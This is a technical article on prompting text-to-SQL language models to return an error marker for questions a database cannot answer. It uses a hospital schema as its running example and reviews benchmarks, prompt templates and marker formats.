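# Making language models flag unanswerable questions when they write database queries

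## What happens when a database cannot answer the question

Text-to-SQL systems translate questions in ordinary language into queries in SQL, the language that most relational databases accept. A relational database keeps its data in tables, with a row for each patient, sale or flight and a column for each of its properties. To get a figure from such a database, a person normally has to know SQL, which tables exist and what their columns mean. Text-to-SQL systems let people type a question instead. Most of them now rely on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text they are given.

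The system sends the model a prompt containing the user's question, some instructions and the schema, which describes the database's tables, columns, data types and links between tables. *NL2SQL is a solved problem... Not!*, a 2024 paper by Floratou, Psallidas and colleagues at Microsoft and the startup Waii, describes this design and adds that many systems also include sample rows or solved examples in the prompt. The model writes a query, and the software runs it on the database. The interface then displays a small table of results, sometimes with a sentence that puts the figure into words.

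Before it runs a query, the database checks the syntax and confirms that every table and column in the query exists. It cannot check whether the query answers the user's question, because it receives only the query.

### A hospital that does not record later deaths

Consider a hospital whose database has three tables:

```sql
CREATE TABLE patients (
  patient_id        INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
  birth_date        DATE,
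  sex               TEXT
);

CREATE TABLE surgery_records (
  record_id         INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
  patient_id        INTEGER REFERENCES patients (patient_id),
  procedure_name    TEXT,
  diagnosis         TEXT,
  surgery_date      DATE,
  mortality_status  TEXT
);

CREATE TABLE surgeons (
  surgeon_id        INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
  surgeon_name      TEXT,
  specialty         TEXT
);
```

Staff fill in `mortality_status` when an operation ends. They enter "deceased" if the patient died during surgery and "alive" otherwise, and nobody updates the entry afterwards. A user who knows none of this asks: what is the one-year mortality rate for patients who have had a heart transplant? The model finds a column with "mortality" in its name and writes:

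```sql
SELECT 100.0 * SUM(CASE WHEN mortality_status = 'deceased'
                        THEN 1 ELSE 0 END) / COUNT(*)
       AS one_year_mortality
FROM surgery_records
WHERE procedure_name = 'heart transplant';
```

If the table holds 250 heart transplants, ten of them marked "deceased", the database returns 4.0 under a heading the model made up, and the interface shows a one-year mortality rate of 4%.

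That figure is the share of heart transplants in which the patient died on the operating table. Every such death also falls within a year of the operation, so the true one-year rate cannot be lower than 4% (leaving aside patients with two transplants). No query can show how much higher it is, because the three tables don't record the dates of later deaths. If thirty more of these patients died in the following twelve months, the true rate is 16%. A transplant surgeon might find 4% suspiciously low. An administrator putting together an annual report probably would not, and with the word "year" in the column heading, nothing else in the result would reveal the mistake.

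### Loud failures and silent ones

The model could have gone wrong in a less harmful way. A one-year rate needs a date of death, and a model may simply write as if there were one:

```sql
SELECT 100.0 * SUM(CASE WHEN p.death_date <= DATE(s.surgery_date, '+1 year')
                        THEN 1 ELSE 0 END) / COUNT(*)
FROM surgery_records AS s
JOIN patients AS p ON p.patient_id = s.patient_id
WHERE s.procedure_name = 'heart transplant';
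```

This query would be nearly right for a hospital that does record deaths. Here the database rejects it, and the user sees an error message such as "no such column: p.death_date" instead of a number. Floratou and colleagues found many such failures when they paired questions from Spider, a standard collection of questions and matching queries, with an unrelated database of crime records. They told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to decline when the database could not answer, but it still wrote a query for 40% of the questions. Those queries typically mixed real parts of the schema with tables and columns that did not exist.

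A query that uses a real but unsuitable column runs without an error, but its result does not answer the question. Floratou and colleagues give another case, a table of singers with columns `cause_of_death` and `year`, where `year` is the year of the singer's first album. Asked how many singers died of covid in 2021, a model is likely to filter on `year = 2021`. The filter on `cause_of_death` is right, which makes the mistake harder to spot for people who do read SQL.

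Software can also turn a database error into a silent failure, in which the query runs but returns a wrong result. Many systems catch the database's error message, send it back to the model and ask for a corrected query. Saxer, Aigner and colleagues (2025), in *Query Carefully*, tried such a repair loop, with up to three attempts, on questions about a database of cancer biomarkers. The database errors disappeared, but the number of wrong results went up. Their test questions all had answers, so the experiment shows only that a query can run and still be wrong. The risk is clearer when a question has no answer, because a model told that `death_date` does not exist may use `mortality_status`, the closest match left in the schema. Better models would probably fail in a similar way even without a loop, since if a model never invents a column, its attempts to answer the one-year question can only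 fail silently.

### The four possible outcomes

If the model has to write SQL, the one-year mortality question can only end in one of these two failures. The usual remedy is to instruct the model, in the prompt, to return a fixed error marker, such as a set phrase, when the schema cannot answer the question. The software then shows the user a message instead of a result. Returning no query is called abstention, whether or not it was the right choice. Apart from loud failures, a question can then end in four ways.

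| | The system shows a result | The system abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **The database can answer the question** | Correct answer, or a silent wrong answer if the query is faulty | False refusal |
| **The database cannot answer the question** | Silent wrong answer | Correct abstention |

Silent wrong answers occur in both rows. A model can pick the wrong column for a question that the database can answer, and to the user the result looks the same as a wrong answer to an unanswerable question. An error marker is meant for the unanswerable questions in the lower row. It may also catch some faulty queries in the upper row, but each abstention there is a false refusal, even if the withheld query would have been wrong. A system that refuses every question produces no silent wrong answers, so a low count of them means little without the number of answerable questions the system refused.

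### What "unanswerable" and "ambiguous" mean

Floratou and colleagues formalized these ideas. They treat two SQL queries on a database D as equivalent if both return the same result whatever the tables contain. A function f assigns to each question the set of non-equivalent queries that answer it, or a special symbol, φ, if the database cannot answer it. A question is ambiguous if the set has at least two queries.

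Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *ABISS*, a benchmark that tests models in dialogue with simulated users, restate the definition with two changes. They replace the special symbol with the empty set, and they add a knowledge base K, which stands for any definitions or documents that the system supplies along with the schema. With S for the set of non-equivalent queries and q for the question:

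f(q, D, K) = { s ∈ S : s correctly answers q on D given K }

- q is unanswerable if f(q, D, K) = ∅.
- q is ambiguous if |f(q, D, K)| ≥ 2.

If the set has exactly one member, the question has one reading and the database can answer it. For the one-year mortality question, the set is empty. It would no longer be empty if the hospital added a `death_date` column to `patients`, so whether a question is unanswerable depends on the database. It also depends on K, since adding a single sentence to K can be enough to make a question answerable.

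"What is the average age of heart transplant patients?" is an ambiguous question for the hospital's database, because it may mean their age at the operation or their age today, and the two queries return different numbers. Sullutrone and colleagues also count "How many of my patients had a heart transplant?" as ambiguous, since there is one valid query for each person who might be asking. A good system would ask the user to clarify in both cases, but it has no useful question to ask about the one-year rate.

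Ambiguity can come from the database schema as well as the user's wording. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) points out that information can be lost when someone defines a schema or writes it out as text. The hospital's schema lists `mortality_status` as TEXT, but omits whether the entries read "deceased", "D" or "died" and the rule that staff never update them. The column's meaning is obvious to the people who fill it in, but a query that treats it as one-year mortality looks reasonable to a person or model with only the written schema.

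The phrase "correctly answers" is the weak point of the definitions, because no program computes f. People have to judge which queries belong in the set, and they disagree. Floratou and colleagues asked two users to mark the ambiguous questions among the 272 in the KaggleDBQA benchmark. Between them, the users marked 112 questions (41%), but they agreed on only about 62% of all the questions. That agreement rate is for ambiguity. People presumably agree more often when a column is plainly absent, but some kinds of unanswerable question are just as open to dispute.

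### Six kinds of unanswerable question

The one-year mortality question is an example of the most common kind of unanswerable question, the **missing column**. The database has no column for what the user asks for, or none for what the query would have to filter on. To recognise this, the model needs a complete list of columns in the prompt. The list is enough for a question like "How many heart transplant patients smoked?", because nothing in the schema resembles smoking. For the one-year mortality question, the prompt must also explain what `mortality_status` covers, because even a careful human reader would miss the problem without that explanation.

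With a **missing link**, all the data exist but nothing connects them. For example, a hospital database can't answer "Which surgeon performed the most heart transplants?" if it has a table of surgeons and a table of operations, but no column in either shows who performed each operation. The prompt has to list the keys, the columns by which rows in one table point to rows in another, because the table names alone would make the question look easy. SQL doesn't require a declared link, so a query that matches `surgeon_id` with `record_id` runs without an error, since both are whole numbers, and credits operations to surgeons at random.

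A **missing value** is harder to detect. Suppose someone asks how many hand transplants the hospital performed in 2025, and no row has "hand transplant" in `procedure_name`. As Saxer and colleagues point out, the schema can reveal a missing column but not a missing value, so the prompt must contain entries from the table itself, or the software must look them up. Dong, Kumar and colleagues (2024) measured how much such entries help, using *PRACTIQ*, their dataset of ambiguous and unanswerable questions. Their best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sorted questions into nine classes with 74.3% accuracy when software searched the tables for entries resembling words in the question, and 77.4% when the prompt contained exactly the relevant entries.

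Whether a missing value makes a question unanswerable is debatable. The query that counts hand transplants returns zero. If the table lists every operation, zero is the correct answer, and by the formal definition the set f has a member. But if staff enter the operation under another name, the question can be answered, zero is wrong, and the user gets no warning. Sullutrone and colleagues have no category for missing values. Dong and colleagues do, but the SQL experts who checked their data often labelled these questions answerable, mostly because they suspected that the value was in the table and the search had missed it.

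Some questions need **outside knowledge**. For example, "How many operations were for conditions on the national list of rare diseases?" requires both the `diagnosis` column and the list, and the database has only the column. In *Know What I don't Know*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022) report a user who asked for a country's balance of trade from a table with columns for imports and exports. The product they studied did not have the formula, which is exports minus imports. Current models can generally supply textbook formulas like this one, so whether knowledge is missing depends on the model as well as the database. A hospital's internal rule for what makes an operation "high-risk" can still be missing, and the model can detect this only if the prompt includes all the definitions the system has.

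A request may also be **not expressible in SQL**. "Why do patients die during heart transplants?" calls for an explanation, which SQL cannot give because it retrieves and computes data. A model can recognize such a request almost entirely from its wording. However, which requests belong in this class depends on the system. *Did You Ask a Good Question?* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) also includes questions about the order of rows or the names of columns, because the text-to-SQL systems of the time did not support the SQL they require. Wang and colleagues include requests for a bar chart, which many products now draw with other software after running the query.

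Last, a question may be **unrelated to the database**, such as "Which airline has the most flights?" asked of the hospital database. The table names are usually enough to tell. In Floratou and colleagues' experiment with the crime database, nearly every question was of this kind, and GPT-4 declined all of them. This result covers only the easiest case, because when a question shares no vocabulary with the schema, the model has no unsuitable column to pick.

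### Where the categories come from

Researchers identified these kinds of unanswerable questions in different ways, and their methods affected what they found. Zhang and colleagues built the first large collection, called TriageSQL. They defined four types by how a system should respond to each: questions improper for any database (show a tutorial), questions that need information the database lacks (name what is missing), ambiguous questions (ask for clarification), and questions beyond common SQL (admit the limit). Unlike the formal definitions above, they count ambiguous questions as unanswerable. They drew 390,000 questions in total from about twenty existing datasets. For the improper questions, they paired small talk from chatbot data with randomly chosen schemas. For the test set, students with SQL expertise picked 500 examples of each type by hand, along with 500 answerable questions.

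Wang and colleagues collected around 3,000 failed user questions to a commercial text-to-SQL product and sorted them by hand. The questions covered more than 30 tables from education, finance, government and other fields. Nearly 20% were problematic, and of these 55% were ambiguous and 45% unanswerable. Missing columns made up 30% of the problematic questions, missing values 7%, unknown calculations 6%, and requests outside the scope of SQL 2%.

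In their introduction, Wang and colleagues say that about 20% of "user questions" are problematic, and Saxer and colleagues repeat the figure in that form, but the sample consisted of failures. It included roughly 600 problematic questions, of which some 270 were unanswerable and about 180 lacked a column. Nobody can work out from the published numbers what share of all the questions put to the product these were. The 20% figure could be too high for questions at large, because problematic questions are probably more common among failures. It could also be too low if the failures came to light because users noticed them, since the count would then leave out every user who believed a plausible wrong answer.

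The study has stronger evidence on why people ask such questions. About 95% of the problematic ones were unintentional. Users had not read the table closely, had left out words as people do in conversation, or had faced a table with several similar columns. Wang and colleagues also found that users could fix 90% of the problematic questions once they saw an explanation of what was wrong.

For PRACTIQ, Dong and colleagues at Amazon Web Services and the University of Massachusetts at Amherst examined public text-to-SQL datasets and sorted problems by the part of the query they affect. Their four unanswerable categories are a missing column in the SELECT clause (the information to report), a missing column in the WHERE clause (the condition to filter on), a missing filter value, and an unsupported join, which is the missing link described above. Wang and colleagues' list doesn't include the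 missing link because they defined problems relative to a single table. None of the four categories covers small talk or requests for explanations, because the taxonomy starts from SQL queries and those questions never had one.

### Deleting columns and collecting questions

Real unanswerable questions are scarce because the people who build text-to-SQL datasets usually make sure that each question has a correct query. All three groups therefore created most of their examples artificially, and for questions with missing data they did so mainly by changing the database. For example, deleting a column that a question's correct query uses makes the question unanswerable without changing its wording. Wang and colleagues made 23,000 problematic examples by altering tables in roughly this way. They changed tables rather than questions because a program can predictably edit a table's fixed structure,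 whereas edits to free text often go wrong. Dong and colleagues instead argue that users often don't know what a database contains, so a mismatch between an ordinary question and an altered database is natural.

They also checked their examples more carefully than the others did. A language model proposed or made changes to Spider databases, software ran the resulting queries to confirm that they worked, and a model then removed examples that did not fit their category. This produced about 2,800 conversations, about 1,100 of which begin with an unanswerable question. Human experts reviewed 20 examples from each problematic category and agreed with the intended label 94% of the time.

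Zhang and colleagues worried, however, that a model might learn to notice when a schema was missing columns and ignore the question. To guard against this, they added decoys, which were answerable questions with schemas from which they had removed one to three columns that the query did not need. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to classify the questions, and scored it by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many cases the model finds with how often it is right. On questions made unanswerable by a deleted column, it scored 0.74 without decoys in the data and 0.49 with them. Much of the higher score seems to have come from noticing that columns were missing.

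Deleting a column can also produce false labels, because the same information may be stored elsewhere. If the hospital's table had an `organ` column, deleting it would cause "How many hearts did we transplant?" to be labeled unanswerable, but a query could still find the answer by counting the rows where `procedure_name` is "heart transplant". A model that answered correctly would then lose a point.

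Saxer and colleagues consider altering tables more controllable but less realistic. For their cancer database, they instead had OpenAI's GPT-4o propose unanswerable questions from the schema and kept 80 after manual review, ten for each of eight categories. This method leaves the schema intact, but it can produce artificial questions, such as one about genes overexpressed in "Martian cancer tissues", which no oncologist would ask.

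The one-year mortality question about heart transplants differs from most manufactured unanswerable questions. When a question is made unanswerable by deleting a column, usually no remaining column has a name like the word the user used. For example, the question asks for a "nickname" and no column has a similar name. A model can flag such questions by checking whether each important word has a counterpart in the schema. It can therefore score well on these tests and still miss the heart transplant question, because "mortality" does have a counterpart in the schema, but the wrong one.

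## Writing a prompt that lets the model decline

A model can return an error marker only if the prompt provides one, and many published prompts don't. Fall 2025 course material from the University of Maryland includes a short program that gives the model the standing instruction "reply with SQLite SQL, not in markdown, just the SQL" and then runs whatever the model returns. If the model refused the one-year mortality question in plain English, the database would try to run the refusal as SQL and report a syntax error.

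A template on prompts.chat, a site where people share prompts, goes further. It tells the model to return only SQL, ask no follow-up questions, and "infer reasonable relationships" where schema details are missing. For the hospital database, that amounts to telling the model to make up the link between surgeons and operations.

LangChain's *How to use prompting to improve results*, a guide to a widely used library for building software around language models, shows an older template with the warning "Be careful to not query for columns that do not exist." This warning doesn't protect against unanswerable questions, because the template allows no reply other than a query. A model that follows it avoids the database error a missing column would cause, but instead writes a query that runs without answering the question.

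A prompt for the hospital that does allow the model to decline could open like this:

```text
You translate questions about a hospital database into SQLite queries.
Reply with one SQL query or with the marker CANNOT_ANSWER, and nothing else.
```

Developers ask for "just the SQL" so that software can read the reply, and the words "nothing else" serve the same purpose. Naming both permitted replies in one sentence helps avoid conflicting instructions. Saxer and colleagues told their model in the base prompt to return only the SQL query, then added rules for when it should return "unanswerable question". If the database cannot answer a question, no reply satisfies both instructions.

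### The schema as text

Next comes the schema. These are the statements that created the hospital's tables, with comments added:

```sql
-- One row per patient
CREATE TABLE patients (
  patient_id        INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
  birth_date        DATE,
  sex               TEXT      -- 'F' or 'M'
);

-- One row per operation
CREATE TABLE surgery_records (
  record_id         INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
  patient_id        INTEGER REFERENCES patients (patient_id),
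  procedure_name    TEXT,     -- e.g. 'heart transplant', 'hip replacement'
  diagnosis         TEXT,     -- reason for the operation
  surgery_date      DATE,
  mortality_status  TEXT      -- 'deceased' if the patient died during the
                              -- operation, otherwise 'alive'; staff never
                              -- update it, so later deaths do not appear
);

-- One row per surgeon; no column shows who performed which operation
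CREATE TABLE surgeons (
  surgeon_id        INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
  surgeon_name      TEXT,
  specialty         TEXT      -- e.g. 'cardiac surgery'
);
```

The quoted values also help the model write correct queries for answerable questions. Without them, a model asked for the death rate during surgery might filter on "dead" or "D". The query would match no rows, and the user would see a death rate of 0%. The data types help a little too, for instance by showing that `mortality_status` holds text rather than a 0 or 1.

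A comment is useful when it adds something the name leaves out. *Amazon Sagemaker endpoint implementation doesn't work accurately*, a support thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes a sample schema for SQLCoder, a family of text-to-SQL models from the company Defog. In that schema, the comment "Unique ID for each product" beside `product_id` adds nothing. But two of the tables have a column called `quantity`, and only the comments show that one counts the stock and the other the items sold. The schema ends with a list of the columns that can join one table to another. The hospital schema marks its one link with `REFERENCES` and also states in words that a link is missing, because a model can easily overlook something that isn't there.

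Another way to write out a schema is to add the first three rows of each table, as LangChain's software does. This takes no human effort, but which values appear is a matter of luck. If the first three operations went well, the word "deceased" never appears in the prompt. Real rows also put patients' data into the prompt. *Schema Guided Abstention Mechanism for NL2SQL*, by Mortensen, Andersen and Hansen, is the source of the one-year mortality example. It uses a format called M-Schema, which gives sample values for each column and lists the links between tables at the end. The paper's illustration mistakenly links orders to `users.id`, although the column in the `users` table is `user_id`. A model that followed this line would write a query that the database rejects, even though the same prompt gives the correct name in its list of the table's columns.

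Saxer and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite their schema with readable names, types, links and comments on the columns. A model can expand abbreviations this way, but it cannot infer from a schema that hospital staff never update `mortality_status`, and might well describe the column as "whether the patient is alive". Someone who knows the data has to foresee that a stranger would misread the name, and write a comment explaining the problem. The prompt also has to include the full schema. If software first removes columns that seem irrelevant, the model cannot tell whether a missing column was removed or never existed in the database.

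### The rule and the marker

With the schema in place, the prompt can state when to decline:

```text
Write a query only if the database holds everything the question asks for.
Go by what each column records, not only by its name. The database may use
a different word from the one in the question.
```

Reply CANNOT_ANSWER if
- a needed column is missing, or the closest column records something else;
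- the query must join tables that no key connects;
- the question depends on a fact or definition missing from this prompt;
- the question asks for an explanation, an opinion or a forecast;
- the question is unrelated to this hospital's data.

The values in the comments are only examples. Do not decline just because
a value is not among them.
```

The words "the closest column records something else" are meant to cover the one-year mortality question. Most published rules have no similar wording. In a prompt for agents, which are programs that let a model run several queries in a row, LangChain tells the model to return "I don't know" if the question "does not seem related to the database". A question about transplant deaths is related to a hospital database, so this rule doesn't apply.

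A developer on OpenAI's forum tried a different condition. The template in *How to get a Text to SQL Model to not answer* tells a GPT-3.5 model to respond with "More information needed" if it is "unsure about the answer or query", but the developer was still looking for a way to make it refuse an input as bare as "Rows". The word "unsure" gives the model nothing to check. The model may show no doubt about a wrong column if the name fits, whereas a rule about columns and keys directs it to check the schema.

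*SCARE* (2025), a benchmark built on electronic health records, does refer to the schema in one of its prompts, which is for a model that reviews generated queries. The prompt defines three types of unanswerable question and gives an example of each: small talk ("Did you grab coffee?"), requests that SQL cannot handle, such as clustering patients by their medication, and requests for missing columns, such as an address. A missing address is easy to detect, though. A question about mortality is harder to flag because the hospital's schema does have a mortality column.

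*LatentRefusal* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the longest rule, written for business databases. The rule lists five traits of answerable questions and nine of unanswerable ones. Answerable questions ask for past data, simple statistics or records that meet a condition, possibly within a time range. Unanswerable ones ask for things such as forecasts, judgements, advice or causes. Only two of the nine traits concern what the database holds (one covers information from outside it, the other live data). A question about the one-year mortality rate asks for a simple statistic about past events within a time range, so it fits the description of an answerable question almost perfectly.

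A rule can also be too strict. Mortensen and colleagues trained a classifier to detect unanswerable questions, and it rejected "Which sets have Italian translations?" because no column had "translations" in its name, although another column held the information. A prompt that tells the model to decline whenever a word has no matching column would make such false refusals more likely. The second and third sentences of the hospital's rule are meant to prevent them.

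The rule doesn't cover ambiguous questions, such as the one about the average age of heart transplant patients. Saxer and colleagues used the same marker for ambiguous and unanswerable questions. This is simple, but a user who only needed to add a word sees the question marked as unanswerable. For the model to ask for clarification instead, the prompt would have to allow a third kind of reply.

The marker should be one exact string that no query would contain by accident, and it should be the same everywhere in the prompt. The developer on OpenAI's forum asks for three different phrases in a single post: "More information needed" in the template, "Unable to answer question", and a longer sentence about missing context. Software that searches the reply for one phrase will miss the others.

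### Examples of both kinds

Few-shot examples show the model what the rule means in practice. The hospital's prompt has four, each with the question written as a comment:

```sql
-- How many heart transplants did the hospital perform in 2024?
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM surgery_records
WHERE procedure_name = 'heart transplant'
  AND surgery_date BETWEEN '2024-01-01' AND '2024-12-31';

-- In what percentage of hip replacements did the patient die in surgery?
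SELECT 100.0 * SUM(CASE WHEN mortality_status = 'deceased'
                        THEN 1 ELSE 0 END) / COUNT(*)
FROM surgery_records
WHERE procedure_name = 'hip replacement';

-- How many hip replacement patients returned to hospital within a month?
CANNOT_ANSWER

-- Which surgeon performed the most hip replacements?
CANNOT_ANSWER
```

The question about deaths in surgery shows the one correct use of `mortality_status`, so that the model neither avoids the column nor uses it for questions it doesn't cover. The unanswerable examples are questions a hospital administrator might ask, because absurd ones would teach the model to decline only absurd questions. The prompt includes both kinds of example because unanswerable ones alone could push the model towards declining everything, and answerable ones alone would never show the marker in use. Mortensen and colleagues' classifier often rejected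 answerable questions that required more than two tables, so the prompt for a larger database should also include a few long queries as examples.

A faulty example can teach the model to invent a column for an unanswerable question. LangChain's guide pairs a sample question about which albums are from the year 2000 with a query that filters on a column called `ReleaseDate`, but that column is in none of the table definitions printed in the guide for the same music database. The guide then demonstrates software that selects the stored examples most similar to a new question, and the faulty example is among the five selected for "how many artists are there?" Running every example query once would have exposed the mistake, because the database would have rejected this one. Somebody who knows the data also has to read the examples, because running them would not catch a query that misuses a real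 column.

### How the prompt ends

The last part is the user's question, in the same format as the examples:

```sql
-- What is the one-year mortality rate for patients who have had
-- a heart transplant?
```

The prompt ends there on purpose, because a language model continues the text it is given, and the words just before its reply strongly influence that reply. The SQLCoder prompt that the user pasted into the Sagemaker thread instructs the model to return "I do not know" if it "cannot answer the question with the available database schema". But that prompt ends with a line introducing the SQL query that answers the question, followed by a tag that opens the SQL, which makes "I do not know" an unlikely continuation.

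The user had asked for total sales to customers in New York and in San Francisco. The model began its query with `c.city`, but the customers table has only an `address` column and no `city` column. It is debatable whether the model should have declined, because a query could have searched the addresses for the city names, but the query it wrote was wrong either way. A reply on behalf of Defog recommended a higher output limit, since the query broke off halfway, and the prompt from Defog's *Model Card for SQLCoder-7B-2*. That prompt still ends with text that announces a query, and it has no rule for declining. The card reports accuracy on six kinds of query, such as joins and ratios, but has no category for questions the model should decline, so a refusal can presumably only lower the score on such a test.

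Defog's recommended prompt for a later model, trained from Meta's Llama 3, has a free slot for instructions. Developers can put a decline rule there, but the prompt also includes the start of the model's reply, up to and including the opening of a block of SQL code. In the thread *Specific Instruction*, Rohith1016 asked for the reply "Table or Column is not present." and reported that the model did not follow the instructions. When Ammad1Ali made a similar complaint in *Model not following {instructions }*, a Defog employee answered that the model's ability to follow instructions "is not fool-proof". People rarely post when a prompt works, so these threads give no failure rate. They concern models that Defog had trained specifically to write SQL, and larger general models are probably easier to steer.

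Saxer and colleagues also ended their prompt with a label for the SQL. Unlike Defog, they prompted the model once more if its reply contained neither a query nor the marker, asking for one or the other. Their repair loop, which replaced database errors with wrong results, used the message "Please correct the SQL query based on the following error message", which does not mention the marker. An error showing that a column does not exist is strong evidence that the model should decline, so a safer message would offer the marker again.

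### Testing rules and examples

Saxer and colleagues built this prompt to find out how much the rules and the two kinds of example contribute. They used Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and OncoMX, a cancer database with 25 tables and 106 columns. They took 99 answerable questions from an existing benchmark. Their 80 questions without an answer fall into eight categories of ten. Four categories are unanswerable in the strict sense: requests that SQL cannot express, missing columns, missing values, and questions that need knowledge from outside the database. The other four are ambiguous because the column, the value, the context or the comparison is unclear.

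Each prompt contained zero, one, three or five examples. Software chose them by finding the stored questions most similar to the one being tested. The answerable examples came from a separate part of the benchmark, and the unanswerable ones came from the set of 80, excluding the question being tested.

| Prompt | Share of the 80 questions that received the marker |
|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.37 (0.35 in another passage) |
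| Rules and unanswerable examples | 0.43 on average |
| Rules and answerable examples | 0.49 on average |
| Rules and both kinds of example | close to 0.8 at best |

The rules alone left accuracy on answerable questions at 0.5. Adding answerable examples raised it to about 0.6, and it stayed there when unanswerable examples were added too. The jump to 0.8 therefore did not happen because the model had started to decline everything. Still, the model got about four in ten answerable questions wrong, and Saxer and colleagues do not report how many of those errors were false refusals.

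How often the model declined depended on the type of question. With rules alone, it declined 60% to 65% of the questions about missing columns, outside knowledge and things that SQL cannot express. With both kinds of example, it declined nearly all of them. The share rose from 30% to 50% for missing values, from about half to all for questions with unclear context, such as "What are the genes that cause it?", and to 90% for unclear comparisons. For ambiguous columns it never exceeded 30%, because the model usually picked one fitting column and wrote a query.

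The 0.37 means that the model, given rules alone, declined about 30 of the 80 questions. Of these, 18 to 20 were in the three easy categories, three involved missing values and about five involved unclear context. The model therefore declined at most four of the 30 questions with an ambiguous column, value or comparison, but a little over half of the strictly unanswerable ones. With both kinds of example in the prompt, it declined roughly 87% of the strictly unanswerable questions. Even that figure may be too low, since a query about "Martian cancer tissues" that returns no rows is arguably a correct answer.

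### How far the result carries

Combining both kinds of example gains about 34 questions out of 80, which is far too many for chance. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds is much weaker, because the gap between 0.49 and 0.43 is about five questions, from one model on one database. Answerable examples may well help the model to decline, since they show which columns the database has and how people refer to them, but five questions are too few to justify dropping the unanswerable examples. Scores for single categories are even less certain. For example, the score for missing values, five out of ten, is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 24% and 76%.

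The source of the unanswerable examples raises a bigger doubt. GPT-4o had proposed all 80 questions, and the software then searched them for the ones most similar to the new question. The prompt for a question about a missing column would therefore often include other questions about missing columns, written in the same style and already labelled "unanswerable question". Suppose the hospital's prompt included "How many bypass patients were still alive after five years?" with that label beneath it. The model could then decline the one-year mortality question by copying the label, without checking the schema. The answerable examples came from another source, so the model may also have learned to recognize GPT-4o's style. A hospital setting up a new system would have to collect real questions that its database could not answer, and its first few examples would be much less similar to new questions.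 The score of 0.8 is therefore better read as what is possible with a large set of similar examples.

The near-perfect score for missing columns may not apply to the one-year mortality question either, because the experiment has no category for a column that has a suitable name but contains the wrong data.

### Prompts without examples, and prompts with labels

Results from other models suggest that a rule without examples can score higher than 0.37. Ren and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-Chat, a general-purpose Chinese model, to judge whether questions were answerable, without giving it solved examples. Its F1 score was 0.97 on a company's internal data, 0.78 on questions from TriageSQL, and 0.70 on AMBROSIA, a dataset that pairs clear questions with ambiguous ones. The rule also seems to fit the company's data best. Several of the unanswerable questions in the prompt concern employees' promotions,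 resignations and performance, and personnel data is one of the six fields in the company's dataset. Ambiguity was the hardest part, as it was for Saxer and colleagues.

Ren and colleagues nevertheless argue that prompted refusal is brittle because it depends on the prompt's phrasing and can fail just when the model is inventing an answer. That is plausible, but they tested only one prompt-based baseline, so their scores cannot show how a different phrasing would perform.

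A longer rule does not seem to reduce accuracy on answerable questions. Sullutrone and colleagues tested ten models in July 2026 with four versions of a prompt. Every version explained that a question may be answerable, ambiguous or unanswerable, and which reply each requires. One version added nothing else, and another added definitions and examples of all the subtypes. The other two named a subtype for the question at hand, either the correct one or the model's own guess from an earlier step. Average accuracy on answerable questions ranged from 68.4% to 69.7% across the versions for one group of databases, and from 76.6% to 77.9% for the other. Refusing an answerable question counted as an error, so the definitions cannot have caused many additional false refusals. All four versions allowed the model to decline, so the study doesn't measure how allowing this affects accuracy.

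Having the model classify the question before it writes anything had mixed effects. Compared with the shortest prompt, it raised the share of unanswerable questions for which the model gave an acceptable explanation. On one group of databases, that share was 82.4% with the model's own label and 89.7% when the prompt contained the correct subtype. But models rarely asked for clarification after wrongly labeling an ambiguous question as answerable, even though the prompt described the label as strong evidence and not as infallible. Qwen3.8-Flash, an open model from Alibaba, asked only 0.8% of the time after making this mistake, compared with 89.5% for the same questions when it had the correct label. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, the figures were 3.0% and 59.6%. These were the two best classifiers of the ten models. In general, more accurate classifiers were less likely to ask when their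 own label was wrong.

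## Forms of the error marker and how software reads them

The hospital's prompt uses a fixed phrase as its marker, which is the simplest form. Developers can choose between several others. In five common forms, a correct refusal of the one-year mortality question could look like this:

| Form | Reply |
|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | `CANNOT_ANSWER` |
| Prefix and reason | `CANNOT_ANSWER: no dates of death after surgery` |
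| Harmless query | `SELECT 'CANNOT_ANSWER' AS error;` |
| JSON object | `{"sql": null, "is_valid": false, "reason": "no dates of death after surgery"}` |
| Tool call | `decline(reason="no dates of death after surgery")` |

### Phrases, prefixes and harmless queries

To detect a fixed phrase, the software strips the spaces around the reply and compares the rest with the phrase. An exact comparison misses a polite sentence with the same meaning. It can even miss the phrase itself. The phrase in LangChain's agent prompt is "I don't know", which a model may write with a straight or curly apostrophe. Searching for the phrase anywhere in the reply catches more refusals but can also match a correct query by accident. If the hospital stored patients' survey answers, a correct query might filter on "I do not know", the phrase in SQLCoder's prompt. An artificial string like `CANNOT_ANSWER` avoids both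 problems.

When the marker is a prefix followed by a reason, the software checks how the reply begins and keeps the rest as text to show the user or write to a log. Lotus, a library for the programming language Elixir, has a parser that returns either a query with its variables or an error called `unable_to_generate` with text attached. Because these are two different kinds of value, the rest of the program cannot easily mistake a refusal for a query. The free text is a weak point because a model may use it to offer "the closest available figure" with SQL, and a program that searches replies for SQL will find it.

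An error marker written as a harmless query suits software that runs whatever the model returns, like the program in the University of Maryland's course notes. It may also suit models trained to write only SQL. The database returns one row under the heading `error`, and the software checks for that heading. If the developer forgets this check, users see `CANNOT_ANSWER` in a results table, which is clumsy but not misleading. The result is worse if the model adds to the query. If it adds `FROM surgery_records`, the database returns the marker once for every surgery. If it adds a filter that matches no rows, the database returns nothing, and the user may take the empty table to mean that no patients died.

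### JSON objects and tool calls

JSON is a text format with named fields, so software can look up each part of the reply by name. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,800 flawed questions and the 1,800 sound questions the flawed ones were made from. Two of its three prompts asked for the fields in the table above: `sql` for a query or null, `is_valid` for the model's verdict on the question, and `reason` for an explanation.

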